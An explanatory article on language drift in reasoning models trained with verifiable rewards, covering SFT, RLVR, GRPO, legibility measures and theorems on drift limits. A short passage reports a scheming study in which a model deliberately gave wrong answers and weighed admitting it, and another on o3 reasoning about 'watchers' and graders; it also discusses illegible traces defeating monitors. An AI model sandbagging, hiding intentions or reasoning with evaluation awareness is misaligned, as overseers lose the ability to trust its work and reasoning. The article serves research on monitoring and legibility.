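# Unnatural language in models trained only on objective scores, and its correction with human demonstrations

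## How language models are trained on human examples and on objective scores

A language model writes text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece according to probabilities it has learned from existing text. Once a model can write, developers have two main ways to improve it. They can collect examples of people doing a task well and adjust the model to write similar things, or they can let the model attempt a task many times and reward the attempts that pass an automatic test, such as a check that the final answer to a maths problem is right or that a program behaves as it should. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, credit mostly the second method for the recent jump in what models can do in mathematics and programming. They also describe how models trained this way move away from ordinary human usage, sometimes so far that people can no longer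 follow them. Researchers call this language drift, and some proposed remedies bring human-made examples back into the training.

A demonstration is an example of a task done by a person and used as training data. Other models now write much of the training data instead, and this difference matters a great deal if the aim is to make a model write like a person.

### Pretraining and the policy

Models work with tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text $w$ of $n$ tokens gives the probability of the whole text:

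$$P_\theta(w) = P_\theta(w_1)\cdot P_\theta(w_2 \mid w_1)\cdot P_\theta(w_3 \mid w_1, w_2)\cdots P_\theta(w_n \mid w_1, \dots, w_{n-1})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the numbers that training changes. In pretraining, developers adjust them to make a huge collection of real text more probable. The Chinese company DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens to pretrain DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base for its reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the text came from plain web pages and e-books, mostly in Chinese and English. The company noticed that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, so even this pretraining text was not purely human.

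A pretrained model continues text, so it may not answer a question it is given. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of "What is the capital of France?", to which a pretrained model may well respond with more questions about capitals. Post-training is everything done afterwards to turn such a model into a usable assistant.

In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions. Post-training research also uses the term for language models, where the action is usually a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$. The policy $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the model seen as a probability distribution over all possible responses. The same prompt can therefore produce different responses on different tries, and training only changes how likely each response is.

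### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers take a dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of prompts with finished responses and raise the probability of those responses. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}} \left[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right]$$

The logarithm turns the product over tokens into a sum with one term for each token of the response. Lambert points out that this is the same loss as in pretraining, except that the trainer leaves the prompt's tokens out of the sum, because the model should learn to produce the answers, not to predict the questions.

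The formula is the same whether a person or a model wrote $y$. For this stage of training InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used about ten thousand examples, mostly written by people. Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used around a million examples, most of them from other models such as GPT-4o. Both count as SFT, but only the InstructGPT data consisted mainly of human demonstrations. A model fine-tuned on another model's prose will pick up that model's habits.

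The objective does not measure whether the response is right. Suppose a demonstration works through a sum in sixty tokens and ends with 77. A policy that reproduces the explanation faithfully but puts most of its probability on 78 at the end gets the problem wrong, yet the objective gives that last token no more weight than a comma. Damani and colleagues saw this in practice when they fine-tuned a model on human repairs of faulty programs. The model's repairs were small and looked human, but often did not work. Another problem, DeepSeek argues in its supplement, is that people's written solutions often leave out the stages where the writer checks or reconsiders a step, so a model that copies them may miss something useful for solving hard problems.

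### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) starts from the result. The policy writes its own attempt $y$, a program called the verifier checks it, and the reward $r(x,y)$ is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails. The objective is the average reward:

$$\max_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)} \left[r(x,y)\right]$$

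Because the reward is either 0 or 1, this average is simply the probability that the verifier accepts an attempt.

Lambert, who belonged to the team that coined the name RLVR, gives two typical verifiers. When the question asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the model has to put its final answer in a box, and a program extracts the answer with a short pattern-matching rule and compares it with 77. When the request is for a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, the program runs unit tests, which check the function's outputs on a few inputs with known answers. Some set-ups give partial credit for passing some of the tests. Plain RLVR does not use human preferences in the reward. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the older method behind ChatGPT, the reward comes from a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, so tone and clarity can count.

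The two objectives look quite unlike each other, but the parameter updates they lead to are close relatives. SFT moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

and RLVR, using the standard policy gradient as *Sparsity Curse* (2026) states it, moves them in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta}\left[r(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

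With rewards of 0 and 1, failed attempts drop out of this second expression, and it becomes fine-tuning on the model's own successes. The important difference from SFT is that RLVR raises the probability of whatever the model wrote when it got the answer right, rather than text that somebody supplied.

This freedom is the reason for using RLVR, since the model is not limited to what people have written. In *DeepSeek-R1*, DeepSeek-AI (2025) trained an experimental model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, without SFT. Its score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, well above the average human competitor. However, the objective covers only what the verifier checks, which leaves out wording, the choice of language, the order of an explanation and the size of a change to a program. Damani and colleagues mention a repair that passes every test but is of little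 use to the programmer who asked for it, because it replaces a whole function with correct but unrecognisable code.

### The reasoning trace and the final output

Most models trained with RLVR write at length before they answer. This text is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought, and the text meant for the user is called the final output. Lambert gives an example in which DeepSeek-R1 responds to a request for a short poem about a goldfish by writing several paragraphs about bowls, fins and rhyme schemes before the poem. The trace can run to thousands of tokens on hard problems, and DeepSeek eventually allowed R1-Zero's responses to reach 65,536 tokens.

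DeepSeek instructed R1-Zero to put its reasoning inside one pair of tags and its answer inside another. The reward gave equal weight to answering correctly and to following this format. The format reward depended only on whether the tags were present, not on the text between them. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the team did this deliberately, to see how the reasoning would develop without interference.

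Sullivan and Koller's notation makes the position of the trace clear. They write $z$ for the trace and $y$ for the answer alone, and treat the model as a distribution over pairs $(z, y)$. The quantity that training maximises is then the probability of the correct answer,

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid x, z)$$

The trace appears here only as something to sum over. A page of clear algebra and a page of gibberish contribute equally to the sum if the model is equally likely to write them and they lead to the right answer equally often.

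The verifier scores the final output differently depending on the task. In mathematics, a user typically sees a few sentences of explanation and a boxed number, but the verifier checks only the number. In programming, the verifier runs the entire program but measures only what it does, and two programs that behave alike can read very differently. Some tasks have no trace. For example, the story-writing model that Damani and colleagues trained writes the story directly.

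Developers can also apply a reward to only the reasoning or only the final answer. In a later stage of training DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek added a helpfulness reward from a model of human preferences, and computed it from the final summary alone to minimize interference with the reasoning. A clearly written answer is therefore weak evidence that the reasoning behind it is also clearly written.

### One step of GRPO

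RLVR needs an algorithm that turns rewards into changes to the model's parameters. The common choice is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization, trained a second model of about the same size to estimate the expected reward of an attempt. GRPO instead estimates this from the rewards of a group of attempts at the same question.

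A step begins with a batch of questions. For each question $q$ the current policy writes a group of $G$ attempts $o_1, \dots, o_G$. (In R1-Zero's training $G$ was 16 and a step covered 32 questions, so 512 attempts in all; *DeepSeekMath* used 64 attempts per question.) The verifier gives each attempt a reward $r_i$. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, and the result is the attempt's advantage:

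$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If only one attempt is correct, it gets 3.87 and the others get −0.26. A correct attempt therefore counts for much more when correct attempts are rare. If all sixteen succeed or all sixteen fail, their scores are the same and the question has no effect on the step. Lambert reports that many teams therefore filter problems beforehand, keeping those that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

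The algorithm then changes the parameters to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\Big(\rho_i A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\Big), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i \mid q)}$$

The ratio $\rho_i$ is the attempt's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. Raising this ratio increases the sum when the advantage is positive and decreases it when the advantage is negative, so training makes good attempts more likely and bad ones less likely. With clipping, raising a good attempt's ratio beyond $1+\varepsilon$ does not increase the sum further, which keeps one batch from changing the model too much.

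Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to questions that nearly every attempt gets right or nearly every attempt gets wrong. Lambert cites a 2025 proposal by Liu and colleagues to drop the division, but adds that dropping it also has a drawback, since a lone success on a hard question may be the most useful example for training the model.

*DeepSeekMath* gives every token of an attempt the same advantage. This matters for language because, when the final answer is correct, training reinforces a superfluous aside or a stray word in another language as strongly as the step that solved the problem.

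### KL divergence

To discuss how far a model has moved from human language, or from its own earlier self, one needs a measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{x} P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is how much more probable a text drawn from $P$ is under $P$ than under $Q$, measured on a logarithmic scale and averaged over such texts. It is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise, with no upper limit.

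The KL divergence between two distributions depends on which comes first. Suppose a model writes exactly like a person half of the time and produces gibberish the other half. With the human distribution first, the divergence is $\log 2$, about 0.69, because the model gives every human text half the probability it has under human usage. With the model first, the divergence is very large, because half of what the model writes has almost no probability under human usage. Sullivan and Koller define language drift with the human distribution first and average the divergence over prompts. They treat the human distribution as fixed but unknown, and do not try to compute it. A KL penalty puts the policy first. The standard form of GRPO includes such a penalty to keep the policy near a reference model, and subtracts it from the objective given above, not from the rewards of the attempts.

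The average SFT loss equals the entropy of the training responses, which training cannot change, plus the KL divergence from those responses to the policy. Fine-tuning on demonstrations therefore reduces the policy's divergence from human text. The plain RLVR objective has no such term, though one can be added.

### Who has to read the text

This drift matters mainly because people read what models write. Users read the final output, and Sullivan and Koller report that drifted prose frustrates users so much that they share tools for translating it into plain English. Programmers have to understand a model's repair to their code before accepting it, and will probably have to maintain it afterwards.

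People who oversee a model also read its reasoning trace, often with the help of a second model, to judge what the first one intends and what it may do next. They lose this evidence when the trace is illegible. Sullivan and Koller consider this the more serious of the two dangers, and point to recent security incidents in which AI agents did things that nobody had asked them to do.

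## What the unnatural text looks like and how it is measured

### Odd language in reasoning traces

DeepSeek noticed early that traces from R1-Zero, the model it trained without SFT, were hard to read and mixed languages, particularly English and Chinese. It later measured the mixing by calculating the share of words in a trace that were in the intended language. Whether mixing amounts to language drift is less clear. Sullivan and Koller point out that bilingual people also switch languages mid-conversation, so a bilingual reader may have no trouble with a trace that is half Chinese.

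The traces of some OpenAI models are much stranger. METR, a research organisation that tests the capabilities of AI models, found a garbled passage when it evaluated GPT-5, and Sullivan and Koller reproduce part of it. Its lines are very short, such as "But forging above" and "Ear illusions", and several have stray quotation marks where a word should be. The passage ends with an ordinary line introducing the final steps of the code.

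In other OpenAI traces, the same few words keep recurring. The best-known examples come from a 2025 study of scheming by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. The blogger 1a3orn (2025), in *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought*, quotes the line "But vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade". In another passage, a model that has deliberately given wrong answers repeats "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times. It then writes "Ok I'm going insane" and considers, in fairly plain English, whether to admit what it did.

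Familiar words can also take on new meanings, which readers may easily miss. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They looked for reasoning about how a task is graded or who is watching. The words "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" were rare early in this training. Later the model used them more often, and increasingly to refer to some grader or overseer outside the task's story. The word "Redwood" became more frequent than "OpenAI" in their five test scenarios. Redwood Research is a real AI safety organisation, but METR had noticed that GPT-5 used the name for almost anything related to safety or evaluation.

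Some of 1a3orn's readers saw nothing odd in "watchers". One commented that anyone who had to write down their thoughts would consider that someone might read them. The comparison between earlier and later stages of training is better evidence that the usage changed than a single quotation, which cannot settle the question.

Sullivan and Koller give an example from a much smaller model, which they trained with RLVR on school mathematics problems. In its trace for a problem about grooming a dog, the model treats the cost of the dog, which the problem does not give, as the cost of the grooming. They interpret this as a change in what the words refer to. However, an ordinary reasoning mistake would look the same, so we would need to see the model repeat the substitution several times before calling it drift.

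### Odd language in final outputs

Complaints about final outputs are milder. Users share translation tools, including one for "Claudish", their name for the style of Anthropic's Claude models. Sullivan and Koller take an example from this tool: "Merge is owner-gated; only owners can land." In plain English, this means that only owners can merge (add changes to the shared code). The Claudish sentence is longer than the translation, and it is hard to read because it states the rule with an invented adjective and then repeats it with "land", a verb that only programmers use in this sense. Some users instead instruct their models to write in Simplified Technical English, a restricted form of English that the aerospace industry developed for maintenance manuals.

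This is anecdotal evidence, and any stage of Claude's training could have produced the style.

Another complaint is that model prose is too uniform. Damani and colleagues list a collapse in diversity and unnatural-sounding responses among the well-documented failures of training on verifiable rewards. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked an openly available model, Qwen3.5-27B, to continue published stories in the author's style. The model often used clichéd similes that did not fit the original, such as "the air hung over the table like a warm cloth". When they asked it to fill in a scientific paper's missing introduction or conclusion, it tended to write a short version of the whole paper instead.

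A reader may find nothing wrong with one such story but notice the sameness after reading fifty. The problem is not specific to RLVR. Li and colleagues trace poor model prose partly to pretraining on text of every quality and partly to reward models trained on ratings from non-experts. They suspect that the current focus on verifiable rewards may make it worse.

### Jose's measurements and the attempt to repeat them

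Most of the examples so far were hand-picked. Jose (2025), in *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought*, tried to count such passages. In a comment on 1a3orn's post shortly before the paper came out, Jose named R1 and xAI's Grok 4 as models with strange traces and said that Alibaba's QwQ had the problem to a lesser extent. As far as he knew, only Anthropic's models did not have it.

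For the main test of R1, Jose used the first 100 questions of GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. He removed the multiple-choice options to make the questions harder and had R1 attempt each one three times. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored every trace for illegibility, with higher scores for text that was harder to follow. R1's traces averaged 4.30, and 29.4% of them scored 7 or above.

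Jose also found that performance fell considerably when he removed the illegible parts of traces. Sullivan and Koller take this as evidence that the text was useful to the model even though people could not read it. But when Jose drew 100 attempts at each of 100 questions, he found very little correlation overall between legibility and correctness, although on many individual questions the more legible attempts did noticeably better or worse.

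The R1 figures have not held up well. Jose had not run R1 himself, but had sent his questions through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to companies hosting the model, and in practice the requests went to a host called Targon. Another pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist (2026), in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, ran Jose's code again with a different host, Novita, and got much more readable traces:

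| R1 on 100 GPQA questions | Targon (Jose's data) | Novita (re-run) |
|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.3 | 2.3 |
| Traces scoring 3 or more | 79.3% | 33% |
| Traces scoring 7 or more | 20.3% | 0% |
| Correct answers | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Incorrect answers | 40.3% | 28.8% |

The 20.3% comes from Jose's stored data, and nostalgebraist could not reproduce the higher figure in the paper. The discrepancy hardly matters, because the new figure is zero. The answers matter more, because they help show which host was running the model properly. On questions where Jose's traces had been highly illegible on average, 78% of the original answers were wrong, compared with 48% for the same questions on Novita. Both hosts apparently ran the model at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision does not explain the difference. The most likely explanation is that something was wrong with Targon's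 copy, but nobody can now compare either host with DeepSeek's own service, which no longer offers R1.

Jose found this convincing and replied that faulty hosting had contaminated his results and that the paper did not give good evidence for some of its conclusions. He thought the results for Alibaba's Qwen models depended less on the host, but was not confident. *What counts as illegible reasoning?* also reports trouble reproducing the behaviour in open models. The evidence that reasoning models often write gibberish therefore rests mainly on OpenAI's models, whose full traces few outsiders can examine.

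### Whether the odd text does any work

The odd words may belong to a more efficient private language. 1a3orn contrasts this explanation with the idea that they are spandrels, the evolutionary biology term for by-products with no function of their own, and also lists four other possibilities. Removing the words should hurt the model's performance a great deal if it thinks in them, but little or not at all if they are by-products. A working language should also have roughly the word frequencies of human languages, where a few words are very common and most are rare.

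Jose's removal test seems to favour the first explanation, but he pointed out that removing a model's usual words forces it to continue from text unlike anything it normally writes, which alone could make it perform worse. He suspects an intermediate explanation, in which the words do not carry the reasoning but training has left the model slightly dependent on them, perhaps because each extra token gives it another round of computation. Schoen, who had read many of the OpenAI traces, strongly agreed. Both expected removing the words to lower performance slightly.

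In discussing the re-run, nostalgebraist and Jose also used the word "useful" in different senses. When nostalgebraist argued that the gibberish did not help R1, the claim was that R1 would have done better with legible reasoning. Jose answered that a model could still benefit from gibberish even if clear reasoning would help it more, and that this would be worrying enough for anyone trying to monitor the model. Both can be right, and the re-run is evidence only about nostalgebraist's claim. It was also nostalgebraist's suspicion, which was not tested, that the gibberish was no better than stopping the trace early.

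Because the reward ignores the wording of the trace, a model can be highly accurate even when its trace is partly nonsense. A student project, *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, trained small versions of R1 on mathematics, and several runs reached high accuracy while producing nonsensical tokens. This result fits both explanations.

The odd text may not all have the same explanation. "Watchers" and "scoreboard" very probably carry meaning, because they appear in sentences that make sense and refer to something relevant to the model's decision. A word repeated ten times in a row is much more likely to be a by-product.

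### Similar text with other causes

A damaged copy of a model, like the one Targon was probably hosting, can write text that looks like drift. So can an undamaged model that has developed shorthand during a task. Several agents (models that carry out tasks with some independence) may settle on short names for files or plans while they exchange messages, and a person who opens the log halfway through will not understand them. This requires no further training. The names exist only in the conversation, so a copy of the model that has not seen the messages will not know them. Drift here means a change in the model's parameters, so it should show up in new conversations too.

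Instructions alone can also produce unreadable text. Sullivan and Koller cite Zhu and colleagues (2026), who prompted models to compress passages into a form that people could not read but models could use almost as well as the original. Sullivan and Koller contrast this with older experiments in which the unnatural language came from training. For example, Mordatch and Abbeel (2018) rewarded simple agents for reaching shared goals, and the agents invented a code of abstract symbols to communicate with each other.

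A different problem is reasoning that never becomes text. A language model can do only a limited amount of computation before it writes the next token, and the trace lets it store an intermediate result and build on it. Hashim (2026), in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that some designs let the model do more of this work internally, which researchers call "neuralese". In September 2026 *The Information* reported, citing an anonymous source, that OpenAI's Astra model used one of these designs, known as recurrent depth or a looped transformer. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, did not deny this but said the depth of Astra's computation was within a factor of two of GPT-4's. If so, Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning.

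Developers can correct drift by comparing a drifted trace with human writing and training the model towards that writing. They cannot correct neuralese this way, because it is a hidden computation and people cannot write demonstrations of it.

### Measuring legibility

Legibility differs from naturalness. A mathematician's terse notes are natural but hard to follow, and a bland summary may be clear even though no person would have written it. Most work on reasoning traces measures legibility, while work on code and stories focuses more on naturalness.

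The most direct way to measure unnaturalness is to ask readers. This is slow and expensive, and the result depends on who the readers are. Li and colleagues trained a model to write more like experts and compared it with the original in blind tests. Readers preferred the trained model in 16 of 18 comparisons of paper sections and in 19 of 20 comparisons of stories. But the readers were the researchers themselves, who describe the study as small and preliminary. The tests also measured only which of the two models wrote better, not whether either wrote like a person.

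A model can grade thousands of traces cheaply, as GPT-4o did for Jose, but it may confuse difficult text with unreadable text. Jose later received feedback that his grader had given some traces inflated scores because the reasoning was hard to follow, although the language was fine. Similarly, in the re-run, a third of the Novita traces scored 3 or more, yet nostalgebraist, after a quick look, judged none of them illegible in any meaningful sense. The share of "illegible" traces is therefore hard to interpret without the cut-off score and some examples from just above it.

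Researchers also disagree about who should be able to read the trace. Jose's grader looked for meaningless text, whereas Bhambri and colleagues (2025) asked people whether they could interpret the traces. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests whether a weaker model can use a stronger model's trace, because developers may rely on cheap models as monitors. A weaker model could be able to use text like Zhu and colleagues' compressed passages even if no human could read it.

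Another easy method is to compare word frequencies in traces with those in ordinary web text and look for extreme outliers, as OpenAI and Apollo Research did. Schoen and Nitishinskaya contrast words like "disclaim" and "illusions" with "watchers" and "scoreboard", and they found the second pair only through extensive manual reading. So the method is good at finding gibberish but poor at finding familiar words with new meanings, which are more likely to mislead someone monitoring the model.

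### Measuring naturalness

For code, the usual measure is token edit distance, the smallest number of tokens one has to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. If a loop stops one step too early and the programmer changes `range(n)` to `range(n + 1)`, the distance is 2, for the plus sign and the 1. Rewriting the whole function might give a distance of 80. Damani and colleagues compare the distribution of edit distances in models' repairs with the distribution in human repairs, so a model has to make small and large changes about as often as people do and gets no credit simply for making tiny ones.

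The measure is objective and easy to compute, but it only counts changed tokens. Renaming a variable that occurs 30 times gives a distance of 30, even though any programmer will understand the change immediately, while swapping one operator for another gives a distance of 1 and may be baffling. The distance also doesn't measure whether the repair works.

Uniform prose needs a measure that covers many texts at once. One approach is to choose a feature of style, such as how a story opens, sort the texts into categories and compare the proportions. If $p_k$ is the share of texts in category $k$, the entropy

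$$H(p) = -\sum_{k} p_k \log_2 p_k$$

measures variety. It is 0 when every text falls into the same category and highest when all categories are equally common. The total variation distance

$$\mathrm{TV}(p, q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k} \lvert p_k - q_k \rvert$$

compares the model's shares $p$ with the human shares $q$. It runs from 0, when the shares are the same, to 1, when the two have no category in common. Suppose that people and two models open their stories in the following ways (the numbers are invented):

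| Opening | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| Description | 30% | 85% | 20% |
| Action | 20% | 5% | 30% |
| Reflection | 10% | 5% | 40% |
| Entropy (bits) | 1.85 | 0.85 | 1.85 |
| TV distance from people | 0 | 0.55 | 0.40 |

Model A opens nearly every story with a description, so its entropy is low. Model B has the same entropy as the human writers, but it often uses openings that they rarely use. Entropy doesn't capture this difference, but the total variation distance does. The distance is 0.4, which means that 40% of model B's stories would need a different kind of opening to match the human proportions. The distance also limits how well anyone can tell the two sources apart by the kind of opening alone. If a story is equally likely to come from a person or from model B, the best possible guesser is right 70% of the time.

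Both measures cover only the features the researcher chose, so a model could match people perfectly on openings and still end every story with the same moral. Neither measure reflects the quality of individual texts, since a garbled story that opens with dialogue counts the same as a well-written one that does. With only a few dozen stories, chance will make two identical sources look different, so a small positive distance is weak evidence of a real difference.

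### Why model judges undervalue expert prose

Given these difficulties, an alternative is to ask a strong model which of two texts is better. Li and colleagues tested this method on pairs in which one text was by an expert. They removed one section from each of a set of published computer science papers and had Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 write replacements of similar length. The same two models then judged the replacements against the originals, with each pair presented in both orders because judges can favour whichever text comes first.

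The judges chose the model's section in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged. For a more structured comparison, Li and colleagues then had GPT-5.6 write a prompt that generates a rubric, a list of marking criteria, for each missing section. With these rubrics, the model's version won every time.

The model's sections may have scored higher because the rubrics mostly listed content from the paper that the section ought to mention. A section that repeated everything scored well, and the human author lost marks for leaving things out. Li and colleagues then had another model repeatedly revise the rubric prompt to raise the human text's score relative to the model's. The new criteria rewarded selecting what to include, writing concisely and keeping to the purpose of the section. On papers not used in this process, the average score of the human sections rose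 from 3.4 to 5.0, while that of the model's sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

Li and colleagues assumed from the start that the human sections were better and searched for criteria that agreed, using only 13 papers, so this reversal isn't independent proof that they were. The result does show that a capable model can tell the two kinds of writing apart on new papers once it has suitable criteria, and that the criteria it writes by default favour its own kind of text. Even with the improved rubrics, Qwen3.5-27B ranked model-written stories and Wikipedia sections above the human ones, while the stronger judges did not. A developer who used such a judge to check whether human demonstrations had made a model's prose more natural could mistake an improvement for a decline.

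## Why rewarding only correct answers lets the language drift

Suppose a model attempts the same maths question four times. One attempt is in plain English and reaches the right answer. Another also reaches it, but slips into Chinese for two sentences on the way. The remaining two are in plain English and wrong. The rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, so GRPO assigns these advantages:

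| Language of the attempt | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | right | 1 | +1 |
| English and Chinese | right | 1 | +1 |
| Plain English | wrong | 0 | −1 |
| Plain English | wrong | 0 | −1 |

The mixed attempt has an advantage of +1, while the three plain ones average −0.33. Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so the update raises the probability of the two Chinese sentences along with that of the algebra around them. After this step, the model is slightly more likely to switch to Chinese on other questions too, even if the Chinese did not contribute to the correct answer.

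### When such accidents cancel out and when they add up

A single group of attempts matters very little. If mixing doesn't affect correctness, the mixed attempt is just as likely to be one of the two wrong ones and get −1. On a harder question, where one attempt in four succeeds, the mixed attempt gets +1.73 a quarter of the time and −0.58 the rest of the time, which also averages zero. Over many questions, the pushes towards and away from mixing should roughly cancel.

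Small accidental changes in wording do not cancel exactly, so they can add up over training. Similarly, the difference between heads and tails after 10,000 coin tosses is typically around 100, although its average is zero. A reward for correct answers does nothing to reverse these changes. They can also become permanent, because a wording that has become very rare hardly ever appears among the model's attempts, so training has few chances to bring it back.

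The effect is much stronger if attempts that mix languages succeed more often, because most training updates then favor mixing. This can happen even if the mixing itself doesn't help. For example, the model may tend to switch languages when it works on a problem for longer, and the extra work may produce the right answer. Training will strengthen both habits, since both occur in the successful attempts.

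Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*, looked for this pattern in a model with 1.5 billion parameters that had first learned from R1's outputs and then went through GRPO. They gave English maths problems to versions of the model saved at different points in this training:

| Training step | Responses with mixing | Average score, mixed | Average score, one language |
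|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.44 | 0.28 |
| 400 | 66% | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| 600 | 58% | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| 800 | 73% | 0.68 | 0.44 |
| 1200 | 86% | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| 1800 | 100% | 0.69 | – |
| 2400 | 100% | 0.69 | – |

They conclude that mixed responses scored above the average of their group, so GRPO made them more likely. This fits most of the table, but at step 1200 the mixed responses scored lower, and mixing still rose to 100% later. The sample also seems small. All the unrounded percentages are multiples of 1/64, so the single-language score at step 1200 may come from only nine responses.

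It is unclear whether mixing languages helps a model reason. Li, Xin and colleagues tested Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview by blocking English words whenever the prompt was in Chinese. Accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, but rose on questions from the Chinese college entrance examination. They offer "undefined" as a plausible example of an English word that might help, since it is a single token with a precise mathematical meaning, while its Chinese equivalents take two tokens and are more ambiguous. But blocking words has the same weakness as Jose's removal test, because the model has to continue from unfamiliar text. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) compared traces with more and less mixing and found no significant effect on accuracy. The rise in the table could therefore come from a habit that helps the model reason or from one that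 merely accompanies correct answers.

### Two theorems about the limits of drift

The four-attempt example shows how odd wording can gain ground, but not how far this can go. Sullivan and Koller study the limits mathematically. In symbols, their measure of drift for a model $\pi$ is

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P^{HL}}\left[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P^{HL}(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot \mid x)\big)\right]$$

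where $P^{HL}$ is the distribution of human language over traces and answers together. They then describe a training run as a sequence of checkpoints, which are saved versions of the model. In an RLVR run, the expected reward never falls from one checkpoint to the next. In an SFT run, the average loss on the training distribution never rises. They also assume that texts have a maximum length and that every possible text has at least a tiny probability, both in human language and under every model.

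For any starting model, there is no upper limit on how much drift an RLVR run can end with (Theorem 1).

The proof constructs such a run. For each prompt, take the trace $z^*$ that people would be least likely to write, and the answer $y^*$ that is most likely to be correct. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that always writes $z^*$ followed by $y^*$, and blend it with the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\pi_n = \frac{1}{n+1}\,\pi_0 + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n+1}\right)\pi^*$$

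The blend's expected reward is the same weighted average of the two policies' rewards. Since $\pi^*$ has the highest possible reward, the blend never scores below the starting model, so moving from $\pi_0$ to $\pi_n$ counts as an RLVR run. All other texts, including nearly everything people write, keep only $1/(n+1)$ of their original probability, which adds about $\ln(n+1)$ to the drift. This increase is about 6.9 for $n = 999$ and about 13.8 for $n = 999{,}999$, and it has no upper limit as $n$ grows.

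According to Theorem 2, SFT does have a limit. For any starting model and any training distribution $D$, there is a finite number $\gamma$ that the drift of an SFT run cannot exceed. The proof splits the divergence for each prompt into two parts:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{HL}\|\,\pi) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P^{HL}\|\,D) + \mathbb{E}_{P^{HL}}\left[\ln \frac{D}{\pi}\right]$$

The divergence of human language from the training data is fixed, since training does not change the data. The other part is an average of $\ln(D/\pi)$ over human texts. Averaged over the training texts instead, this quantity is the divergence from the training data to the model, which SFT keeps at or below its starting value. Human texts may be more or less common in the training data, but because every text has some probability there, the ratio $P^{HL}/D$ has a largest value $r_{\max}$ and a smallest value $r_{\min}$. Sullivan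 and Koller use these to show that

$$\mathbb{E}_{P^{HL}}\left[\ln \frac{D}{\pi}\right] \le r_{\max}\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(D\,\|\,\pi) + (r_{\max} - r_{\min})$$

so the whole divergence stays finite. (A further factor allows for a difference between the prompts in the training data and those people write.)

The limit can be very large. If an ordinary sentence is a million times more common in human usage than in the training data, then $r_{\max}$ is at least a million. Theorem 2 also covers any training data, so a model fine-tuned on gibberish would stay within a finite distance of human language while still writing gibberish. If the data match human usage exactly, both ratios are 1 and the limit shrinks to the drift of the starting model. SFT then cannot take the model further from human language than it was at the start, which is the theoretical argument for using human demonstrations.

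### Permitting drift and causing it

Theorem 1 shows that drifted policies with a high reward exist, but not that training will find them. The proof blends in $\pi^*$, which no training algorithm would do. Sullivan and Koller likewise say that RLVR allows drift but does not cause it by itself, and that in practice an SFT run can drift more than an RLVR run on the same task.

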